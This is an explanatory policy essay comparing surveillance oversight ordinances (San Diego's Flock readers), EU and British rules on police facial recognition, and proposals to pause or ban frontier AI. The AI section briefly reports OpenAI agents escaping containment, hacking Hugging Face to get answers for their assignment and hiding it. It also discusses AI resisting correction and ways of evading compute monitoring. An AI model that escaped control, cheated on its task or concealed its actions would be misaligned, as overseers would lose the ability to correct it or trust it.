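San Diego has twice switched off a network of streetlight cameras, once before it had a surveillance ordinance and once after. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The Sustainability Department wanted them for data on traffic and parking, and the police took more than a year to realize that about 3,000 streetlights had cameras. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, an immigrant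 and refugee group that campaigned against the cameras.

San Diego detectives began using footage from the cameras in 2018, and residents began to object. By late summer 2020 the cameras were off. The mayor, Kevin Faulconer, had ordered the shutdown, and the council backed a surveillance ordinance only afterwards, in November, as Wray reported in *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances* (2020).

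The ordinance finally passed in 2022. The next year, the police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with Flock license plate readers. In June 2023, the Privacy Advisory Board members present voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the proposal, but two members who had drafted a favorable opinion were absent, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). One of the drafts before the board, the board's *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, stated that the police had not provided critical information that the ordinance required.

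Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reports that the council approved the plan less than six weeks later, nearly three years after the first shutdown. Seven of the nine members voted for the cameras and six for the plate readers, according to Government Technology. These were the first technologies to complete the ordinance's review, according to City of San Diego's *SDPD receives City Council approval to use smart streetlight, automated license plate* (2023). The city had thus used its ordinance to approve new cameras after shutting down the old ones without one. At that point, San Diego's experience strongly supported the view that rules entrench surveillance.

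The council's support for the readers then fell away.

| Date | Occasion | Members against the readers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | First approval | 3 |
| December 2025 | Annual review | 3 |
| June 2026 | City budget | 4 |
| October 2026 | Committee vote, plus one member's announcement | 5 |
| November 12, 2026 | News of alleged police misuse | 6 |
| November 16, 2026 | Annual review, held early | 7, with two absent |

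In June 2026, four council members tried to cancel the $2 million-a-year contract for license plate readers through the budget but fell one vote short, according to Voice of San Diego. Gotta reported in *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026) that the budget restored some library hours and did not cut the license plate readers.

In October, Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, withdrew his support because people feared that immigration agents would use the data. A week later, four members of the budget committee voted to end the program. One of them, Kent Lee, had voted to keep it the year before. PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026) explains that this made five votes, enough to pass the measure in the full council but one short of the six needed to override a veto. The mayor, Todd Gloria, wanted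 to keep the readers and argued that the city had "established the strongest privacy protections and public oversight". The police chief, Scott Wahl, said the readers had helped in more than 900 cases.

On November 12 news broke that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Raul Campillo, until then a firm supporter, withdrew his backing, which gave opponents the sixth vote. The next day Gloria said he would not veto a decision to end the program, because "safeguards alone are not enough". On November 16 the council voted 7–0 to end it.

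The shutdown was quick. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. By the end of the week, Flock had disconnected its service, and the company that supplied the cameras was going to remove them at no charge. The council went ahead despite the city's sunk costs, including about $3.5 million for installation and related work.

### Whether the review caused the vote

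The order of events makes it hard to credit the vote entirely to procedural rules, although supporters of such rules can point out that it took place at the ordinance's annual review. The readers had survived the previous annual review, even though everyone knew by then that a configuration error had let outside agencies search the database. Opponents had gained their fourth vote by the time of a budget fight and their fifth by October, before the review. They gained the sixth because of a news story.

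According to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a republished KPBS report, the review was due in December as usual, but the council president, Joe LaCava, moved it to November because of recent events. The review did not uncover the scandal, which had already prompted the earlier date. Gloria had said that the city audited the system every week and reviewed every search, but the public learned about the alleged misuse from the press.

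The council could also have acted without the ordinance. The four members in June were using the council's ordinary power over the budget, and with a fifth vote they could have passed a budget without the contract, subject to the mayor's veto.

Still, the ordinance probably helped. It let the council end the program in the middle of a budget year. Without it, the council would have had to find another route or wait until the following June. The ordinance also made members vote on the readers every year in front of hundreds of residents, which gave opponents a regular occasion to organize. Because the council had approved the readers on conditions, a supporter such as Campillo, who said his support had "never been unconditional", could change sides without admitting to a mistake.

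The review was the setting for the vote but only a minor cause of it. The larger causes were fear of immigration enforcement, a well-organized coalition formed during the first fight over cameras, and an alleged abuse that was easy to understand.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, examines 40 cases in which an organization abandoned an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. In the common process it describes, someone first discovers a harm and works out its cause. People then publicize the problem and argue with the organization, which eventually decides to stop using the system and shuts it down. These phases can repeat, as they did in San Diego, where the public argument lasted years.

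The study helps explain where an oversight ordinance can matter. An audit could lead to discovery, and a hearing gives the two sides a place to argue. In San Diego, the ordinance contributed much more to the argument than to discovery. But Johnson and colleagues chose cases that ended in abandonment, so their study cannot show how often similar campaigns fail or whether rules make failure more likely.

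### How far plate readers can stand in for facial recognition

None of the regulated police forces described so far has given up facial recognition entirely, so this section uses San Diego's plate readers as the test case. Most of the differences between the two technologies made the plate readers easier to remove.

Plate readers log every car that passes, so almost every driver has a personal reason to object. But police run retrospective facial recognition searches on particular suspects, and most people will never know whether they have appeared on a list of candidates. San Diego's plate readers were also mounted on 500 streetlights, where the public could see them, and one teenager protested by wearing a costume Flock camera on her head to the October committee meeting. Facial recognition software runs on an office computer and needs no new equipment in the street.

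The readers also came from a single vendor that billed annually, so a council that cancels the contract ends most of their use. Canceling a facial recognition contract may achieve less, because a detective can ask a fusion center or a neighboring force to run the search for free.

San Diego was in one respect a harder test, because the police credited the readers with hundreds of cases, far more than the few dozen facial recognition searches that most regulated police forces report in a year. If reliance made removal impossible, it should have done so there. San Diego also gives little support to the idea that people come to accept the technology as they get used to it. The PANA article describes a bigger outcry over the second set of cameras than over the first, and council member Sean Elo-Rivera observed that some of the most persistent opponents were young people, who have lived with such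 technology for the largest share of their lives.

The council withdrew its approval, but the shutdown may not last, because the police can propose another system, as they did after the first shutdown. In the model of waiting, *q* was the chance that society manages to withdraw a technology that turns out to be harmful. San Diego counts as a success in that model, but the model assumes that a withdrawn technology stays withdrawn.

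### Judged against no law and against a ban

There is only weak evidence that rules entrench surveillance more than having no law does. San Diego offers a rough comparison. Its police used the first cameras for about two years, with no ordinance in force, before the city shut them off. They used the plate readers for roughly two and a half years under the ordinance. If the rules made removal harder, they did not delay it by much. But the two systems differed in many ways, and the city had not bought the first one for the police.

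Oakland also refused a surveillance project before it had an ordinance. In 2013 it was planning to expand its Domain Awareness Center, a hub that would have brought together more than 700 cameras, license plate readers and facial recognition software. After protests, the council rejected the expansion, according to Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance*. So a council can reject a project without a formal procedure, but only if it knows about the project. Oakland's police had used cell-site simulators since 2006 but first described them in public at a privacy commission meeting in 2016. Kaminski is probably right that formal reviews lean toward approval, but where there is no law, police can adopt technology without any review, which makes adoption even easier.

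Symbolic compliance is the only effect that could make rules worse than having no rules, because it gives officials a defense they would otherwise lack. San Diego's officials relied heavily on that defense. In December 2025 Campillo cited the city's strong policy as a reason to keep the readers, and Gloria was still making the same argument ten months later. The argument may well have kept the program running for an extra year. But it also committed officials to the safeguards, and they abandoned the program within days when the safeguards appeared to have failed.

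Procedural rules look worse compared with a ban. When San Diego's police wanted cameras again in 2023, they needed a majority of the council to approve a policy. If the city had banned the cameras in 2020, the police would first have needed a repeal, despite opposition from the privacy board and a large coalition. That would have been harder, though far from impossible. Virginia's ban lasted one year and New Orleans's lasted nineteen months, both shorter than San Diego's first shutdown, which happened without a ban.

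Much of the difference between rules and a ban is that rules allow the technology. A city that permits searches will have more of them, and its police will come to rely on them. A legislator who settles for rules despite having the votes for a ban probably makes a later ban harder to pass, but one who never had the votes gives up little. San Diego's coalition won an ordinance first and a shutdown four years later, a counterexample to advocates' fear that winning a limited law would use up their political capital.

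### A comparison that could settle it

KPBS reported that 20 places around the country had voted to disable, reject or end their use of Flock in 2025. A researcher could start by counting how many of the 20 had oversight ordinances. That number would mean little without knowing how many similar places kept their license plate readers, and how many of those had ordinances.

Places that pass ordinances tend to have strong opposition to surveillance already, as San Diego did. They would probably drop the technology more often even without an ordinance, which could hide any entrenchment that the ordinances cause. A fair comparison would match cities by size, politics, crime, strength of local opposition and how long their police had used the technology. It would then follow each city for several years to see whether it dropped the technology, brought it back or expanded the permitted uses.

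Even perfect matching would leave very few cases. By January 2022, seven jurisdictions in California and fifteen elsewhere had oversight ordinances. If all 22 use plate readers, and 5% of such places would drop them each year without an ordinance, about five withdrawals would be expected in five years. If ordinances halved that rate, the expected number would be between two and three. The chance of seeing two withdrawals or fewer would be about 10% if ordinances had no effect, and only about 50% if they halved the rate. Following ten technologies in each place would help, but less than it seems, because one council and one scandal can affect all ten.

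Researchers could better account for the differences between cities by finding places where chance decided when the rules took effect. Close votes would be ideal, but California's first six ordinances passed unanimously and San Francisco's passed 10–1. Delays are more promising. San Diego's council first backed its ordinance in November 2020, but in January 2022 the city was still negotiating with its unions and waiting for the final vote. Union negotiations have little to do with how residents feel about cameras, so researchers could compare cities delayed by them with similar cities whose ordinances were already in force.

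Comparing rules with bans would be harder, because few cities have banned a technology that their police already relied on. For facial recognition, researchers would also need other agencies' search logs. Without them, they could record that a city's police had stopped using the technology when detectives had only switched to asking another agency to run their searches.

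## Bans with exceptions in the EU and police guidance in Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both a ban and procedural rules for police facial recognition. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes. Retrospective searches remain legal, but the Act classes the software for them as "high-risk", so its sellers and users have to follow set procedures. Britain, which had left the EU by then, has neither a ban nor a statute specific to facial recognition, and its police scan millions of faces a year under policies they wrote themselves.

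### When EU police may scan a crowd

In June 2023 the European Parliament backed a full ban on live identification. It gave this up in negotiations that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows live use only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

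- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The list does not authorize anything by itself. A member state must first pass its own law allowing some or all of these uses, and in a state without one, the ban has no exceptions. Where a state has such a law, the police go through several steps:

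1. They assess how the system would affect fundamental rights and register it in an EU database.
2. They ask a court, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, to approve the particular use.
3. The court or authority checks that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people sought.
4. The police use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.
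5. They notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products.

In an emergency, police can start scanning before they have approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone can be based on a match alone.

The EU AI Act counts searches made after "limited short delays" as live identification, so that police cannot record a crowd, wait two minutes and call the search retrospective. But Article 5 forbids only the use of live systems, whereas San Francisco's ban also covers obtaining and keeping them. A European police force can therefore buy the cameras and install them across a city before it has a permitted reason to switch them on.

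The Act is stricter about building databases. It bans the sale or use of AI that collects faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for a facial recognition database, and it lists no exceptions for the police. Clearview used this method to build its collection.

### The weaker rule for stored images

Most police searches are retrospective. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) lists 16 member states whose police already conduct such searches. Austrian police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects, a rate of about 14%.

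Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use these searches to look for a suspect or a convicted person must get approval from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They must also record every use in the case file and report their use annually. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

The approval rule has a large exception for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts linked to the offense. This exception covers the ordinary search, in which a detective has a still of a robber and wants a name. In Montana the detective would need a warrant for this search, but under the EU rule nobody outside the police has to approve it. The approval rule mainly covers searches for someone the police have already identified, such as checking a week of station footage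 to see where a known suspect went.

### Fines for companies and for police

A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Biometric Update's *EU publishes rollout schedule for AI Act* reports. Breaches of the duties in Article 26 carry a lower maximum of €15 million or 3%. But each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a government that wants to scan crowds could set its police force's fine at zero.

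The prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. About a year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced enforcement and that responsibility was spread across many national bodies. It is unclear how many member states have passed laws to use the exceptions, so the approval procedure also has no track record.

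### Hungary and Budapest Pride

The ban faced its first serious test within weeks, when Hungary's parliament changed the law on assemblies in March 2025 so that police could forbid Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a forbidden march became a petty offense with a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Hungary was well equipped to identify marchers, since according to Tracol its facial recognition databases hold 30 million photographs, about three for every resident.

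Civil liberties groups argued that the plan broke the AI Act. If the searches counted as live, the groups were plainly right, because going to a march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. But Hungarian police identify people by sending images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with its database. If the institute answered during the march, the search might count as live, because the definition includes "limited short delays". If it answered a week later, the search was retrospective, so Article 5 did not apply, and the duties in Article 26 had not yet taken effect.

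Searching the same photograph of a marcher could therefore be legal or illegal depending on how quickly somebody processed it. The delay makes little difference to the marcher, who gets the fine either way. The critics' main fear, that people will stop going to protests, applies to both immediate and delayed searches.

The march went ahead in June 2025 with a record crowd. The police announced in July that they would not fine those who had attended, so no court had to decide whether the searches would have been live. The turnout is also evidence against the claim that facial recognition keeps people away from protests, though perhaps only weak evidence, since many people came to defy the government.

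### The amendment of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing many high-risk duties, including those for law enforcement, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The approval, documentation and reporting rules for retrospective searches will therefore take effect 16 months later than planned.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) traces the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Lawmakers reached a political deal in March, and the ban took effect less than nine months later, on December 2, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.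 The statute's procedural duties, by contrast, were delayed by more than a year.

A prohibition has a practical advantage because a company can stop offering a nudification app without waiting for a technical standard, whereas many high-risk duties depend on standards that European standards bodies were late in finishing. But asking a judge to approve a search doesn't require a technical standard either. That duty was delayed because it is in the same part of the Act as the duties that depend on standards, and lawmakers could have exempted it from the delay.

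The new prohibition also has limits. It bans the sale of any system designed to make such images, but it covers a general image generator only if it is foreseeable that users will make them with it and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Regulators will have to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which is much like enforcing a procedural rule.

### How Britain's police got permission

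London's Metropolitan Police, or Met, first tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. No act of Parliament specifically authorized its use. The police relied on common-law powers, which courts have long recognized as part of the duty to prevent crime, and on general data protection and human rights laws.

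In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Edward Bridges, who had challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition cameras. The judges found the use proportionate but objected that no clear guidance limited where the police could put the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. Tracol treats the force's continued use of the technology as a sign that courts cannot secure compliance. That seems unfair to the court, because it had objected to a lack of rules, which the police could then write.

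The Met's policy of September 2024 supplies such rules. It allows live scanning in crime hotspots, places where missing people are likely to be, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also allows scanning to protect major events and important sites. Senior officers must authorize each deployment after assessing whether it is proportionate, which includes considering how it might affect protests.

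Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy. Officers had stopped Thompson after cameras near London Bridge matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) records that the claimants lost on every point in April 2026. The judges called the chain of command "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch and found the rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

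The court did not decide whether the police use facial recognition too much in London. The claimants never argued that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of London it covered and how well it worked. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. British courts have so far told the police to write a policy and approved the one they wrote. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

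### What the London cameras produced

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | Not given | 173 |
| Rail police trial, reported September 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | None directly |

The first row combines the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) with the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The false alert rate of 0.0003% is a share of all faces scanned, but the share of alerts that are false matters more to someone the police have just stopped. If each arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, so at most about 1% of them were false, which is still a good result.

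Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. Whether it was insignificant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 13.5%, as in London's population in 2021, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about four times in a million. If it was 40%, that would happen about 1% of the time, and chance becomes a plausible explanation only if the share was around half. Even if chance doesn't explain the imbalance, the algorithm need not be biased. False matches usually involve lookalikes, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by.

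*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, although its cameras scanned about as many faces as those in Croydon. The software made few mistakes in either place, so good accuracy does not guarantee useful results. The lack of arrests may be because commuters included fewer wanted people, or because the watchlists differed.

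The Met also reports in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. A before-and-after comparison of one area cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of everything else that changed there. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the Met flags are not the serious criminals it talks about.

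Police use of live facial recognition is growing quickly. The Met's cumulative total of arrests using the technology rose from just over 1,400 in October 2025 to more than 2,100 in April 2026 (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). The force planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). Some local councils have also deployed live systems, and in September councils across England asked for more regulation (Peters, *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout*, 2026).

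### A law that arrives after the vans

The British government consulted on a legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026. It responded in November, after spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a specific law, a binding code of practice, tests for bias and an independent watchdog. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

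The proposed test for live scanning requires officers to believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". That is true of central London at nearly any hour, so the test would exclude very little unless the code of practice tightens it.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of both technologies. He welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He had also seen differences in how police forces ran their deployments. As of mid-November the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

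The uses of live facial recognition are widening. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) covers government documents describing live scanning for administrative immigration enforcement. The campaign group the3million warns that errors in immigration records could lead the cameras to flag the wrong people, which even perfect face matching would not prevent.

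Britain's record fits the idea that relying on a technology entrenches it. By the time Parliament votes, the police will have a much larger fleet of facial recognition vans and thousands of arrests to cite, and the government is not offering an option to stop using the technology. The record is weaker evidence that rules entrench a technology, because police use began to grow before there were many rules.

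### Whether the exceptions hollow out the European ban

Tracol calls Article 5 a partial ban with "many broad exceptions", and Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks whether the ban is much ado about nothing. Lawmakers defend the exceptions as "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined" in recital 33 (SpringLex copy), one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles.

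The EU ban still prohibits a good deal despite its exceptions, since most of what the Met does with live facial recognition would be illegal there. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had criminal records but were just attending the carnival. An EU court could hardly have approved this, because checking on past offenders is not one of the purposes the Act lists. Routinely scanning a crime hotspot for everyone on a long watchlist would also be illegal, since the Act requires a specific target.

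The critics have a stronger case about what the ban leaves out. The ban in Article 5 covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of crime and public security, so scanning for administrative immigration checks might fall outside it and come under data protection law instead. Retrospective searches also stay legal, and Hungary's plan showed how much a government might do with them.

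The other weakness is that Article 5 lets police build a working camera network in advance, which they need in order to find a kidnapped child quickly. To expand scanning legally, a later government would have to amend an EU regulation, which is much harder than repealing a city ordinance. But it could also use the cameras illegally and rely on its own regulators to do nothing.

| | EU, live | EU, retrospective | London, live |
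|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden unless national law permits a listed purpose | Permitted | Permitted |
| Who approves | A court or independent authority | The same, but nobody for an initial identification | Senior police officers |
| Emergencies | Approval within 24 hours | Approval within 48 hours | Police decide |
| In effect | February 2025 | December 2027 | September 2024 policy |

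## Proposals to pause frontier AI and proposals to regulate it

People who want to pause frontier AI fear a mistake that nobody could undo. In the model of waiting, they put *q*, the chance of a successful withdrawal, close to zero. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that humanity might not recover if a superintelligence, meaning an AI far smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, pursued goals of its own. They think humanity could probably survive other dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or mass unemployment.

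They expect that because of how developers build AI. An automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model, so nobody writes its goals directly. Engineers cannot reliably interpret those numbers or predict how the model will act in situations unlike its training. Developers can fix bad behavior in today's models after they see it, but if a system could resist correction, people might be unable to fix it after the first serious failure.

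How likely this is remains a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey that MIRI's proposal cites, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These researchers know the field, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

Supporters of a pause also doubt that blocking a release would be enough. In July 2026 it emerged that over a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban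 Artificial Superintelligence* says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered an internal exercise. The damage was limited, though, so the incident is much stronger evidence that developers can lose control of a system than that the loss could be permanent.

### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that the labs use the time to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major lab paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

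In its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the institute instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the statement's one-sentence text. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

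Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement would let labs keep training larger models as long as the result was not superintelligent. It does not specify who would decide when a model is too close to superintelligence, or when enough scientists agree to lift the prohibition. The prohibition is a moratorium because it could be lifted if its conditions were met, but it would work like a ban if scientists never agreed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, disagrees with both labels. He says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

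The institute published a poll alongside the statement, in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not establish this, since some of the 95% may only want rules or have no opinion.

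### A treaty with chip inspectors

MIRI's proposal is meant to supply what the statement leaves out. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and each be able to check the other. The treaty would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is lower than what some existing models took to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but no developer could train another with that much computation.

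Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make, so a large secret project would have trouble getting enough of them. Any building with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be monitored.

A rough calculation shows why 16 is a sensible number. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, and training might achieve 40% of that. To reach the upper limit, 16 of them would need:

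10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A small hidden cluster could finish a run of 10^22 operations in about 18 days. Its operator could therefore evade the approval process but would struggle to complete a forbidden run.

That protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a run of 10^22 operations could then produce what takes 10^24 today. A single invention can also cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is thought to have cut it about sevenfold.

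For this reason the treaty would also forbid research that advances AI toward superintelligence, a ban its drafters say they are "not excited" about. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to watch them. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper, which is much harder for inspectors to detect than chips in a building.

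The treaty has no end date. Its drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend). Other possible conditions are a consensus on which methods work and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously. The drafters expect that meeting such conditions could take decades.

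The treaty's drafters concede that it would forgo some benefits of AI and give up the American lead. Critics also worry that a regime that tracks chips and interviews scientists could serve authoritarian governments. The drafters answer that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon, because those who think it unlikely or far away would see little to justify the surveillance.

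### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines a ban with a moratorium. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban would permanently forbid building or deploying superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The moratorium would stop work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

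After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The moratorium would therefore lead to fairly strict procedural rules. Companies that violated the law could lose the right to exist, and people could go to prison for up to 20 years.

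How the pause ends depends heavily on who runs the government. A president who disliked the AI industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty. One who liked the industry could fill them quickly and approve weak rules, as long as the rules were clear.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In March, Sanders had already tried a more indirect approach with *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Inspectors can easily see whether someone is building a data center, but the moratorium would not stop companies from training larger models in the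 data centers they already have.

| | What it forbids | Who checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not specified | After at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Coalition inspectors and intelligence agencies | Years of success in alignment research, among other conditions |
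| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | A new federal department | Never, unless Congress repeals it |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Developing systems that took 10^25 operations or more | The same department | When the department is staffed and has set rules |

### Whether the bill bans existing AI

The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that existing models have some of them. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

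Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. If the sponsors are right, their bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and someone who guesses wrong could go to prison, because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

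The objection is correct about the text, though the sponsors may have intended some of this reach. According to their announcement, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which makes most sense for models that already exist. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a business could not tell from the list of traits which systems were safe to keep.

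The main definition has a similar problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Senator Sanders' office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reports on the introduced bill describe it as covering systems that exceed human performance. A model that only matches human performance would therefore be illegal under the summary but might be legal under the bill. Neither version specifies which people or tasks to use for the comparison.

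In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" banning recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) would be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it. A narrower bill would be clearer only if it defined the term.

### Laws that require plans and reports

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires AI companies to publish how they manage risks but does not limit what they can build. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and issue a report when they release a new model. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can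 reach $1 million per violation.

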